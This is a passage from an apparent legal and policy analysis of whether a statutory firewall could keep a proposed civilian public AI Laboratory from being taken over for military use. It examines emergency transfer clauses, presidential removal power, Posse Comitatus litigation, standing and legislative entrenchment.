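In November 1943, Congress gave the president the power to declare the Public Health Service's commissioned corps a military service, and it kept that power in the Public Health Service Act of 1944. Truman used it on June 21, 1945, after Germany had surrendered but before Japan had. His declaration covered "the period of the present war", which legally lasted until a peace treaty with Japan took effect on April 28, 1952, almost seven years after the fighting ended.

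The corps was by then supporting troops in Korea, and Truman wanted to keep it military. Two days before the treaty took effect, he used a temporary law to renew its military status. On July 3, 1952, Congress extended some of his wartime powers again but left this one out, and the corps became civilian. Because the president's authority expired unless Congress renewed it, opponents did not need to pass a law or overcome a veto.

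Congress later made the power easier to use. Under 42 U.S.C. 217, the president can now declare the corps military in wartime or in "an emergency involving the national defense" that he has proclaimed. The emergency that followed the September 11 attacks would probably qualify if the president named this provision, as the National Emergencies Act requires. Parascandola had no information on whether presidents used the power during the wars in Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, although corps members supported both.

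Unlike the seizure laws, Section 217 changes people's legal status. If the Laboratory's charter gave its scientists commissions like those of health officers, perhaps to offer better pay and pensions, a similar clause could put them under military orders. Ordinary civil servants and contractor staff would not face that risk.

### Ships, survey officers and the Coast Guard

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency, has a small uniformed corps that operates its ships and aircraft. A section of the U.S. Code titled *Cooperation with and transfer to military departments* lets the president transfer NOAA's officers, vessels, equipment and stations to the military whenever "in the judgment of the President a sufficient national emergency exists". The military must return them when, "in the opinion of the President", the emergency has ended.

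In 1962 President Kennedy delegated the president's functions under an earlier version of this law to the Commerce Secretary, whose department now includes NOAA. The delegation still applies, so the cabinet member responsible for NOAA can send its ships to the Navy. The military department has to pay the costs, which might discourage casual requests.

During the Second World War, NOAA's predecessor, the Coast and Geodetic Survey, sent many of its officers and several ships to the armed forces. The survey ship *Pathfinder* joined the Navy in 1942, charted waters in the Pacific and returned to the Survey in 1946. The Navy also took the *Oceanographer* in 1942 but scrapped it in 1944, and a duty to return equipment does not help an agency recover equipment that has been scrapped.

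The Coast Guard's transfer clause is the easiest of these wartime clauses to invoke. Under 14 U.S.C. 103, the Coast Guard moves from the Department of Homeland Security to the Navy if Congress so directs in a declaration of war, "or when the President directs". It stays there until the president returns it by executive order, and in the meantime the Secretary of the Navy can change its operations to match the Navy's. Before 2006, any declaration of war moved the Coast Guard automatically. Congress ended the automatic transfer but kept the president's power to order one.

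President Franklin Roosevelt transferred the whole Coast Guard to the Navy on November 1, 1941, five weeks before Pearl Harbor. Truman returned it to the Treasury Department on January 1, 1946, four months after Japan's formal surrender, though the law did not require him to return it at all.

The Coast Guard is a weak model for a civilian AI program because it is always an armed service, even when it belongs to a civilian department. Section 104 is still relevant, however. If Congress lifts legal restrictions on the Navy during a war or emergency, the section lifts the same restrictions on the Coast Guard, even if Congress doesn't mention the Coast Guard. A charter that tied the Laboratory's purchasing or staffing rules to the Pentagon's could lose its protections in the same way.

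| Agency or service | Trigger | Who decides | What it covers | How long | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, section 91 | None | President | Nuclear material and weapons | No limit | None stated |
| Atomic Energy Commission, section 108 | Declared war or national emergency | Congress, then the licensing agency | Licensed plants and nuclear material | While the war or emergency lasts | Power ends with the war or emergency |
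| NASA | None | President | Work mainly tied to weapons or defense | No limit | New decision by the president |
| FAA | War | President | Any function or facility, with staff | Not stated | None stated |
| Public Health Service corps | War or proclaimed defense emergency | President | Legal status of uniformed officers | The war or emergency, or less | Automatic when the period ends |
| NOAA | "Sufficient national emergency" | President or Commerce Secretary | Officers, ships, equipment and stations | Until the president thinks it is over | Return required |
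| Coast Guard | Declaration of war that says so, or none | Congress or president | Entire service | Until the president ends it | Executive order |

### Does writing the override down limit it?

Supporters of these clauses can argue that an emergency will come whether or not Congress plans for it. If the charter says when the military may step in, what it may take and when it must leave, a president who goes further breaks a specific rule. A president who transferred the FAA in peacetime would have to explain why Congress had written "If war occurs". If the statute did not address transfers, he could claim to be acting in what Jackson called the "zone of twilight".

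Small details in these clauses have sometimes limited the military. In January 1969, National Guard units ran more than half of the active air defense sites in the continental United States, and some had missiles with nuclear warheads. The units could not take custody of the warheads because their members were not Defense Department employees. According to the Department of Defense, a separate federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. Officials followed this rule even though it was inconvenient and the Guard was already under military operational control.

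The opposing argument is that a written clause makes an override respectable. It tells officials that the program's civilian status is temporary and gives them a procedure for ending it. They can then draft plans, hold exercises and train replacements years in advance, as the armed forces did at Sandia and as President Johnson ordered for the FAA. The military's readiness to take over then becomes an argument for letting it do so. A president who uses the clause also acts within Jackson's strongest category of presidential power, because Congress has authorized the action.

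The history supports this second argument wherever the president decides when the clause applies. Section 6 set no conditions for Truman or Eisenhower to meet, and the Commission lost most of the stockpile without anyone breaking or amending its charter. NOAA's clause mentions an emergency and a duty to return what the military takes, but the president judges both. The Public Health Service's broader clause shows another danger, that Congress can loosen a wartime clause once military control is familiar.

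The first argument is stronger when someone other than the president controls when the powers start or end. The powers in Section 108 begin only after a vote by Congress. The health officers' military status ended in 1952 because it would lapse unless Congress acted. In both cases the president had to persuade Congress.

Even a strict transfer clause would not stop a rated order to the Laboratory's cloud company. A deadline for returning what the military took would work less well for model weights than for people, buildings and ships, because the Pentagon could return the files on time and keep a copy.

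## Can a statute bind a future president?

Even if Congress leaves transfer clauses out of the Laboratory's charter and no older law covers what the president wants to do, he could still argue that the Constitution lets him ignore the firewall. Or, without making that argument, he could replace the people who apply it. The Supreme Court made replacing them easier in June 2026.

### Limits that courts have enforced

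The Laboratory would exist only because Congress created it, and it could spend only money Congress had appropriated. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to raise armies and to "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". If Congress can regulate the military, it ought to be able to ban military work at a civilian agency.

The Supreme Court enforced a limit of this kind in *Little v. Barreme* (1804), a case from the undeclared naval war with France. Congress had let the Navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's navy secretary told captains to stop ships sailing from those ports as well, and Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship, after it left one. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Little owed damages because the statute did not authorize the seizure and his orders could not make it legal.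 Marshall thought Adams might have had the power to order the seizure if Congress had not specified which ships the Navy could take.

By the same reasoning, a firewall would remove any power a president might otherwise have had to redirect the Laboratory. The threat of damages would deter officials less today, though, because courts now rarely let people sue federal officials personally over national security decisions. Even in Little's case, Congress reimbursed him for the damages in 1807.

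In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court enforced limits that Congress had set on the president, even during a conflict that Congress had authorized. President George W. Bush had set up military commissions at Guantánamo Bay to try suspected terrorists. Salim Hamdan, once Osama bin Laden's driver, argued that the commissions broke Congress's rules for military trials, and the Court agreed, 5–3. The Court said a president may not disregard limits that Congress has properly placed on his powers, even if he could have acted alone had Congress set none. At Bush's request, Congress authorized new commissions within four months of the ruling.

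The Supreme Court has never let a president disobey a statute on the ground that he commands the armed forces, but it has let one do so under his power to recognize foreign governments. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), it held that only the president has this power, so Congress could not make the State Department list Israel as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem.

### The claim of preclusive power

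Recognition is a preclusive power, meaning one that Congress cannot limit by statute. Some government lawyers believe that military command is another.

They made the claim most forcefully after the September 11 attacks. On September 25, 2001, John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote that no statute could limit the president's decisions about how much force to use against terrorists. The office's opinions guide the whole executive branch. In October, Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without the warrants that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required. Yoo defended the program in November, writing that the Act "cannot restrict" the president's ability to conduct warrantless searches that protect national security.

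Inspectors general from five agencies reported in 2009 that Yoo's November opinion had not discussed the steel seizure case. It also had not discussed a section of the 1978 Act that allows surveillance without a warrant for only 15 days after Congress declares war.

Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in October 2003, thought the analysis was badly flawed. He replaced it in May 2004 with an opinion that relied mainly on Congress's authorization of force against those responsible for the attacks. The Justice Department published a similar defense in January 2006, after newspapers revealed the program. It argued that Congress had authorized the surveillance and that, if it had not, the 1978 Act was unconstitutional as applied to the program.

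A president's lawyers would probably make their arguments in the same order in the Laboratory's case. They would first look for a statute that seemed to permit the override, such as an authorization to use force, because that would put the president in Jackson's strongest category. If that failed, they would claim preclusive power.

There is a reasonable case for some preclusive power. A commander cannot wait for a vote before choosing a target, and the members of Congress who wrote the charter might have left office years before the crisis. Suppose a foreign cyberattack was shutting down hospitals and only the Laboratory's newest model could find the software flaw behind it. If the charter barred all military use, many people would want the president to use the model anyway, and a judge might find a way to allow it.

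That argument supports using one model for a few days to stop an attack, but it does not show that a president can turn a civilian agency into a weapons developer. Yoo accepted that Congress can refuse to pay for a war, so a ban on spending the Laboratory's money on weapons work would be hard to challenge even under his theory. A clause restricting which software commanders may use in battle would be much easier to challenge.

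### What earlier presidents claimed

David Barron and Martin Lederman, then law professors at Harvard and Georgetown, tested the claim of preclusive power against history in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008), a two-part study in the *Harvard Law Review*. They looked for times when a statute restricted what a president wanted to do during a war, and recorded how he responded.

For most of American history, they found, presidents in this position obeyed the law, asked Congress to change it, or interpreted it in a way that gave them what they needed. Presidents hardly ever claimed a right to disregard the statute, and such claims became common only after Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950.

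In 1940, for example, Franklin Roosevelt wanted to give Britain 50 old destroyers in exchange for the use of British bases, but Congress had restricted transfers of military equipment. His attorney general, the future Justice Robert Jackson, interpreted the restriction loosely enough to allow the destroyers. But Jackson also advised that a 1917 law barred Roosevelt from including some small torpedo boats still under construction, so Roosevelt left them out.

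Barron and Lederman accept one preclusive power, which they call superintendence. This means Congress cannot put troops under a general who does not answer to the president. They do not think the power lets a president ignore laws about what the troops may do.

In *Crisis and Command* (2010), Yoo argued instead that the presidents Americans most admire succeeded by using their powers broadly in emergencies. Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor usually sympathetic to presidential power, disagreed with him, concluding in a 2008 article that Congress and the president share power over military operations and that the president has no exclusive military powers.

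Neal Katyal, who had argued Hamdan's case, and Richard Caplan described the episode that most challenges Barron and Lederman's account. In May 1940, Roosevelt secretly approved wiretapping, although the Supreme Court had read a 1934 statute as forbidding it. He told Jackson he was convinced that the Court had never meant its rulings to cover grave matters of national defense. This still fits Barron and Lederman's account, because Roosevelt was interpreting the law instead of claiming to be above it. But for the people whose phones the FBI tapped, the effect was the same as if he had claimed to be above it.

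Barron and Lederman have the stronger argument about constitutional power. A president might obey a statute for political reasons, so a record of obedience does not prove that he had to. But defenders of preclusive power usually appeal to tradition, and the study shows that this tradition is fairly recent. The wiretapping shows that enforcement could still fail. A president might never need to call the Laboratory's firewall unconstitutional if his attorney general was willing to decide, in secret, that it did not apply to national defense.

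### Replacing the person in charge

The Laboratory's head would make many of the decisions that determine what the firewall prohibits in practice. One head might refuse any contract with an arms manufacturer. Another might decide that a model for ranking surveillance images is "data analysis" rather than weapons work, lend the Pentagon an early copy "for testing", and stop funding the office that audits how customers use the models. Each decision might be defensible, so a president who could choose the head might be able to get around the firewall without openly breaking the charter.

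Presidents have also dismissed officials to find someone who would obey. In October 1973 Richard Nixon wanted Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in, fired. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. The Justice Department's third-ranking official, Robert Bork, then fired Cox. A judge ruled the following month that Bork had broken the department's own regulation, but Cox had already been replaced and was not seeking reinstatement.

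Congress used to protect some officials by allowing the president to fire them only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. In March 2025, Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave none of the reasons the statute allowed and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

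The Supreme Court upheld the firings 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president, who can use it only through subordinates. If the president cannot fire them, they stop answering to him, and voters cannot hold him responsible for what they do. Roberts relied heavily on a 1789 debate in the First Congress, which he read as settling that removal belongs to the president. Because the power comes from the Constitution, he wrote, it is "as much outside Congress's control" as the powers to pardon and veto, which makes removal a preclusive power.

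Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she argued that the Constitution does not mention removing officials, that early Americans disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also predicted "chaos" in the lower courts because the majority had left so much open.

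The majority left a good deal open. Roberts gave the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples of bodies that Congress charters but that have no executive power. He also set aside specialized courts and the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrower ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Either way, the Laboratory could not easily copy the Federal Reserve's arrangement, because the Court tied it to the history of the early national banks.

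The Laboratory's lawyers could argue that it runs experiments and has no executive power. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties". The FTC does this when it makes binding rules, judges companies and sues them, but a research agency does little of that. Government lawyers would answer that the Laboratory spends public money, awards contracts and decides who may use a powerful technology. They would probably win if the charter also let the Laboratory set safety rules for other developers.

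Judges are still deciding when a statute can bind a president. In November, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that a federal appeals court was considering whether Trump could remove members of two obscure boards.

The charter still binds a new head after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Roberts cited the steel seizure case to show that a president is not all-powerful, and an order to build a weapon at the Laboratory would be illegal whether the head was loyal or independent. But a loyal head is less likely to refuse the order or tell anyone about it.

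### The takeover of the Institute of Peace

Congress founded the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation that studies conflicts and helps resolve them. It is a closer match for the Laboratory than the FTC is, because it does research and doesn't regulate anyone. Under its charter, the president could remove an appointed board member only for serious misconduct or inability to serve, or if most of the board or most members of certain congressional committees recommended it.

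In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to shrink the U.S. Institute of Peace as far as the law allowed. On March 14 he fired its appointed board members without using any of the charter's grounds for removal. The three remaining members, who sat on the board because of their government jobs, then replaced the Institute's president and transferred its headquarters to another federal agency, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025). Two of the three were the secretaries of state and defense. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, needed a police escort to enter the building, according to the America First Policy Institute's *U.S. Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson* (2025). The new leadership dismissed most of the staff.

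The courts then ruled in this order:

- On May 19, 2025, Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the fired board members. She found that the Institute was part of the government but had no executive power, so Congress could protect its board. JURIST's *US federal judge rules Trump lacks authority* (2025) quotes her description of the takeover as a "gross usurpation of power". She also voided everything the new leaders had done.
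- On June 27, three judges of the D.C. Circuit suspended her ruling during the government's appeal. They thought the Institute did exercise executive power, because it "shapes foreign affairs" through grants and fellowships abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings*.
- In July the fired members asked the full court to reconsider. The suspension was still in force on November 26, when the D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025) refused to lift part of it.
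- By then the court had paused the appeal to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The Supreme Court's decision took away the board members' easiest argument, that *Humphrey's Executor* protected them, but it did not settle whether the Institute has executive power. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still lists as ongoing *Pippenger v. U.S. DOGE Service*, a related lawsuit by former staff that depends on the board's case.

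The June order is bad for the Laboratory because, if giving fellowships abroad counts as executive power, sharing models with a French research partner probably does too. The takeover also required no emergency power. Trump fired the appointed members and relied on two cabinet secretaries, including the head of the Pentagon, whose seats Congress had written into the charter. If the Laboratory's board had ex officio seats like these, a president could quickly gain control of it the same way.

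### Voice of America's firewall

Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, has fared better in court. In 2020 Congress passed a law to protect it from political interference. The head of its parent agency, the US Agency for Global Media, appoints and removes the broadcaster's director, but the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains that both require approval from the separate International Broadcasting Advisory Board.

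Soon after returning to office, Trump fired every member of that board except Marco Rubio, who sits on it as secretary of state. Michigan Public (2025) notes that Rubio, as a senator, had helped lead the group that passed the 2020 law. The parent agency put the broadcaster's director, Michael Abramowitz, on leave in March 2025 and later tried to reassign him to a shortwave radio station, and Abramowitz sued.

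On November 10, 2026, three judges of the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency could not remove Abramowitz without the board's approval. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that Congress meant the rule as "a durable barrier against any breach of the firewall" protecting the broadcaster's journalism. She found it compatible with *Trump v. Slaughter* because the president can fire the board, and the board can fire the director. The director is an inferior officer, one who answers to someone below the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has twice let Congress restrict the removal of certain inferior officers, but the justices did not address whether Congress still can in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

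The law professor Jonathan Adler doubts that the ruling will last. In Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), he points out that six of the board's seven seats are empty, so it cannot vote to remove anyone. Until the Senate confirms new members, Abramowitz stays even if the president wants him removed. Pillard treats the president's power over the board as adequate control, but Adler questions whether it is adequate when the board cannot act. He expects the government to take the case to the Supreme Court.

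Adler's objection is strong before the present justices. But Trump emptied the board himself, and he could solve much of the problem by nominating new members. If the ruling survives, Congress could give the Laboratory's scientific director similar protection by requiring a separate board to approve any dismissal. The president would still control the board's membership over time, but he would need the Senate to confirm new members.

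### The Posse Comitatus Act

The Laboratory's charter would keep civilians out of military work. The closest tested equivalent of this firewall is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which limits the military's role in civilian policing. Congress passed it at the end of Reconstruction, after white Southern politicians objected to federal troops guarding polling places. The act makes it a crime to use the armed forces "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, but prosecutors have almost never brought a case.

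The main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act, a group of old laws that let a president use troops against a rebellion or when ordinary law enforcement has failed. The Posse Comitatus Act also doesn't cover National Guard members while they serve under their state's governor, as they normally do. It applies to them only when the president calls them into federal service.

Courts have also struggled to decide how much military help counts as executing the laws. In 1973 Native American activists occupied the village of Wounded Knee in South Dakota, and the Army lent federal agents armored vehicles and advice. Judges in the resulting trials disagreed about whether this broke the Act. In 1981 Congress settled part of the question by expressly letting the military share information and equipment with the police. The Laboratory could face a similar dispute if the Pentagon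 asked it for advice or the loan of a model and denied that either was military work.

### Troops in Los Angeles and Illinois

In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard members and 700 Marines to the area. He called up the Guard under 10 U.S.C. 12406 rather than the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 applies during an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

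Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco ruled on June 12 that Trump's call-up of the Guard was illegal. An appeals court suspended his order within hours and sided with Trump a week later, saying that judges must be highly deferential when reviewing a president's decision to call up the Guard.

Breyer then held a trial on the Posse Comitatus Act. He learned that the troops' training materials listed 12 law enforcement activities that the Act forbade, but that commanders had heard that a "constitutional exception" allowed four of them, including crowd control and traffic control, when troops were protecting federal property or personnel. No statute contained this exception. On September 2 Breyer ruled that the government had violated the Act, which requires express authority to use troops for policing, and barred it from using them that way in California. The appeals court suspended his order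 two days later, when only about 300 of the troops remained in Los Angeles.

In October, Trump used the same call-up law to send Guard members to the Chicago area. Judge April Perry blocked the deployment, and on December 23 the Supreme Court refused to let it go ahead during the lawsuit. The majority thought "regular forces" probably meant the full-time military, not civilian agents. On that reading, a president could use this provision only where the military could legally enforce the law but was unable to. The Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids military law enforcement, so the government had to name another source of authority, and it had not. Three justices dissented. A week after the ruling, Trump said he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

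The Posse Comitatus Act was effective in the Illinois case, where the justices used it to narrow a separate law that appeared to give the president what he wanted. The Laboratory's lawyers could similarly ask a court to read the Defense Production Act in light of the firewall. But Trump had relied on a fairly narrow call-up law. If he had invoked the Insurrection Act, he would have had an express exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, and the states would have had to argue that his reasons for invoking it were false. The Los Angeles case shows the danger of unwritten exceptions. Soldiers there had clear instructions about what the law prohibited, but their superiors then told them that a third of the prohibitions did not apply.

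### Orders that nobody hears about

Unlike the Los Angeles deployment, an override of the Laboratory's charter might be secret, particularly if it consisted of one copied file and a classified legal opinion. Bush's surveillance program ran for more than four years before the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

An administration can also get around a funding ban by secretly raising money elsewhere. In 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from supporting the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. White House staff kept the rebels supplied with money from foreign governments, private donors and secret arms sales to Iran. They argued that the ban did not cover the National Security Council, where they worked. If the charter restricted only the Laboratory's use of appropriated funds, a later president could seek outside money for military work there.

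A charter could make it a crime to breach the firewall, and the penalty might worry junior staff. But the president controls the prosecutors and can pardon anyone who carries out his orders. In December 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people who had faced prosecution over the Iran-Contra affair. Under *Trump v. United States* (2024), a president also has broad immunity from prosecution for his own official acts.

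Investigators often depend on records, and the law that preserves presidential records is now in dispute too. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* describes an October 2026 hearing on the White House's attempt to do away with the Presidential Records Act. The judges pressed the government's lawyer to identify any limit on a president's authority over his work documents.

### Finding someone who can sue

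Even if an override became public, a court would hear a challenge only from someone with standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that a ruling could fix. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued over an Army program that collected information on civilians. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, 5–4, because the program's existence had not harmed them in any specific way.

Secrecy makes it harder for a statute to bind a president. In 2006 a judge in Detroit ruled that the NSA's surveillance program was illegal. An appeals court threw out her decision a year later because the journalists and lawyers who had sued could not prove that the agency had listened to them. The evidence they needed was a state secret.

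California and Illinois had standing because the president had taken control of their own Guard troops. It is harder to name anyone in that position at the Laboratory:

- A citizen who wants public AI to stay civilian has a political grievance that millions of people share, and courts do not accept that as an injury.
- Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue just because the executive branch ignores a law they voted for.
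- A researcher fired for refusing weapons work has a clear injury. Civil servants, however, usually have to take such complaints to an administrative board first. Abramowitz avoided this only because the court decided that Congress had not meant the rule to cover his case.
- The contractor could sue over its contract, but it might prefer to keep its other government work.

Foreign partners who lost access, or a company whose confidential data the Pentagon took along with a model, might have stronger legal claims than anyone the firewall was meant to protect.

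### Deference and delay

A plaintiff with standing still has to persuade judges who are reluctant to second-guess the executive branch on security. The D.C. Circuit showed that reluctance in September 2026, when it upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Laboratory would be especially vulnerable to decisions about security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the administrative board hearing his appeal could not review the reasons for the denial. If the Laboratory's safety auditors needed clearances to see its most capable models, an official could remove them from the work by revoking those clearances, without mentioning the firewall.

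The Court said in *Egan* that judges defer to the executive in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Judges also defer less when the dispute is about what a statute means than when it is about how serious a threat is. In the Illinois case, the justices did not have to decide how violent Chicago was, because they could rule on the meaning of "regular forces".

A correct ruling can also come too late to prevent harm. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit let the government, while it appealed, withhold money from foreign news networks supported by the US Agency for Global Media. Bloomberg Government's *Split DC Circuit Blocks Court Orders Pausing Global Media Cuts* (2025) quotes Pillard's dissent, in which she warned that the networks would "no longer exist in any meaningful form" by the end of the case. At Voice of America, the judge found that the government had repeatedly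 refused to obey his orders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Abramowitz v. Lake*. He later ordered the government to restore the broadcaster's operations, a decision that sent more than 1,000 employees back to work for the first time in a year, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

The government can complete a challenged action without winning in court. CBS News' *Appeals court says Trump lacks authority to build White House ballroom* covers an August 2026 ruling that Trump needed Congress's approval for the ballroom. A divided Supreme Court then let construction continue during the lawsuit, according to Law360's *High Court Allows Trump To Continue Ballroom Construction*. Officials can also withdraw an order before a court finishes reviewing it. That month the D.C. Circuit cancelled a ruling against a freeze on federal grants because the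 budget office had already rescinded the memo, as Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reported. A president could likewise order the Laboratory to share a model, let the Pentagon take what it needed, rescind the order and ask the judge to dismiss the case.

Delay would hurt an AI program more than a broadcaster. Voice of America's journalists could come back after a year and report that day's news, but the Laboratory's researchers would come back to models a year out of date, if they had not already taken jobs elsewhere.

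## Can one Congress bind the next?

A president who wants weapons work from the Laboratory can avoid most of these court fights if Congress changes the charter. The members who wrote the firewall might try to prevent a later Congress from doing that by declaring the firewall permanent or requiring a two-thirds vote to change it. Lawyers call this entrenchment, and American courts do not enforce it against Congress.

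### The rule against entrenchment

The rule that one legislature cannot bind the next came from England. William Blackstone, the 18th-century jurist, wrote that "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." He reasoned that every Parliament has absolute authority, so an earlier one cannot be superior to a later one. Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, notes that American legislatures are not sovereign in this way, because the people bind them through constitutions. American courts therefore have a different reason for the same rule, which is that legislators who want to bind their successors have to amend the constitution, and that takes more than their own votes.

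In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold a large area of western land to speculators who had promised some of its members a share. The next legislature cancelled the sale, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. In the Supreme Court case *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that one legislature cannot limit the next one's power to make general laws. But he held that Georgia could not take back land that innocent buyers now owned, because "the past cannot be recalled by the most absolute power." He relied partly on a clause of the Constitution that bars states, but not Congress, from impairing contracts.

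Rock Creek Park in Washington, D.C., is a closer parallel to the Laboratory. Congress "perpetually dedicated" the land for the park in 1890, and a later Congress ordered a fire station built there. The government had charged nearby landowners for the value the park added to their property, and some neighbors sued to stop the construction but lost. The Supreme Court said in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932) that the dedication expressed only "the will of a particular Congress which does not impose itself" on later ones. A charter that made the Laboratory civilian "in perpetuity" would have no more legal force than that dedication.

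Justice Stephen Breyer restated the rule for the Court in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about prison sentences for crack cocaine. He wrote that a later Congress remains free to repeal an earlier statute, modify it or exempt a new law from it.

### The argument for letting Congress bind itself

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts should abandon the rule that one Congress can't bind the next. They point out that the Constitution gives Congress legislative power without saying how successive Congresses share it. They find Blackstone's point about equality inconclusive, because a rule that let every Congress bind its successors would also treat all Congresses equally.

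Posner and Vermeule illustrate their case with a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It could replace the paved paths with gravel, and a later majority that wanted bicycles would have to pay to repave them. Nobody would call the gravel unconstitutional. They ask why the legislature may not instead ban bicycles and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban, since both methods make it harder for a later majority to allow bicycles.

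Entrenchment can also be useful, because people cooperate more readily with a government that can keep its promises. A foreign hospital might share patient records with the Laboratory only if it believed that the Pentagon would never get a model trained on them.

A later majority could get around a two-thirds clause by repealing the clause first and then the firewall. Posner and Vermeule would close this loophole by also requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the clause itself.

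Rappaport and McGinnis gave the most developed reply in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003). They argue that the Constitution's drafters adopted the traditional rule against entrenchment, and that entrenchment would in effect let Congress amend the Constitution by majority vote. In an earlier passage, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), they imagine a Senate rule against tax increases that later Senates could not change, and say it would work "exactly as if it were a constitutional prohibition". Posner and Vermeule had answered that an entrenched law is weaker than an amendment, because it cannot change the Constitution and an amendment could overturn it.

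Rappaport and McGinnis generally accept entrenchment as good policy only when a law needs the same supermajority to pass as to repeal. By that standard, a Senate that passed the firewall 51–49 should not be able to require 67 votes to repeal it.

Sterk's *Retrenchment on Entrenchment* (2003) makes a different criticism, that Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched law. The Laboratory's head could then face two conflicting statutes with no judge to say which to obey. Roberts and Chemerinsky's *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) also defends the traditional view.

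Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, thinks the dispute has become "an academic parlor game". The Constitution lets each house set its own rules, so in his view a later Congress decides for itself whether it has validly passed a bill, regardless of what an earlier Congress required.

Posner and Vermeule show that the constitutional text leaves more room for argument than most lawyers assume. But their park example leaves out an important difference. A majority that wants bicycles badly enough can pay to remove the gravel, but no amount of spending lets a majority short of two-thirds override a two-thirds clause. Their best real example is also weaker now. In 2002 they cited the Senate's rule requiring 60 votes to end debate, which the Senate's other rules protected from change by a simple majority. In 2013 a simple majority of senators got around it for most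 nominations by voting to reinterpret the rule.

### How a later Congress could undo the firewall

The most direct method is a bill that deletes the firewall from the charter, but it would attract attention, and members would have to defend their votes. They could avoid some of that by leaving the firewall in place and ordering a particular weapons project "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Courts generally read those words as overriding any conflicting earlier law.

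Congress could put such an order in a bill about something else. The yearly defense bill is an obvious choice because it is long and has passed every year for more than six decades. Spending bills are another, and Congress already uses them to extend the Defense Production Act.

The Tellico Dam in Tennessee shows how effectively a later law can override an earlier one. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a federal agency from finishing the dam because it would destroy the habitat of the snail darter, an endangered fish. Congress had kept funding the dam after passing the Endangered Species Act, but the Court refused to treat the funding as an exception to the Act. The next year, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added a clause to a spending bill ordering the agency to finish the dam despite the Act "or any other law". The House accepted his amendment in less than a minute without hearing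 it read. President Carter signed the bill, and the agency closed the dam's gates that November.

In a crisis, Congress might pass a new emergency law without discussing the Laboratory. Three days after September 11, 2001, it authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks. A 1971 law barred the government from imprisoning citizens without an act of Congress. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the 2001 authorization was such an act for a citizen captured in Afghanistan, though the authorization never mentioned detention. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court held that the same authorization did not change the rules for military trials. Whether an equally broad law overrode the firewall would probably depend on whether judges saw building AI weapons as a normal part of using force.

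Congress could also stop funding the Laboratory without changing its charter. In 1995 it ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that advised members on science. The office closed that September, but Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it. The Laboratory's firewall could likewise remain in the U.S. Code after the Laboratory had lost its staff and computers.

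### When the new law does not mention the old one

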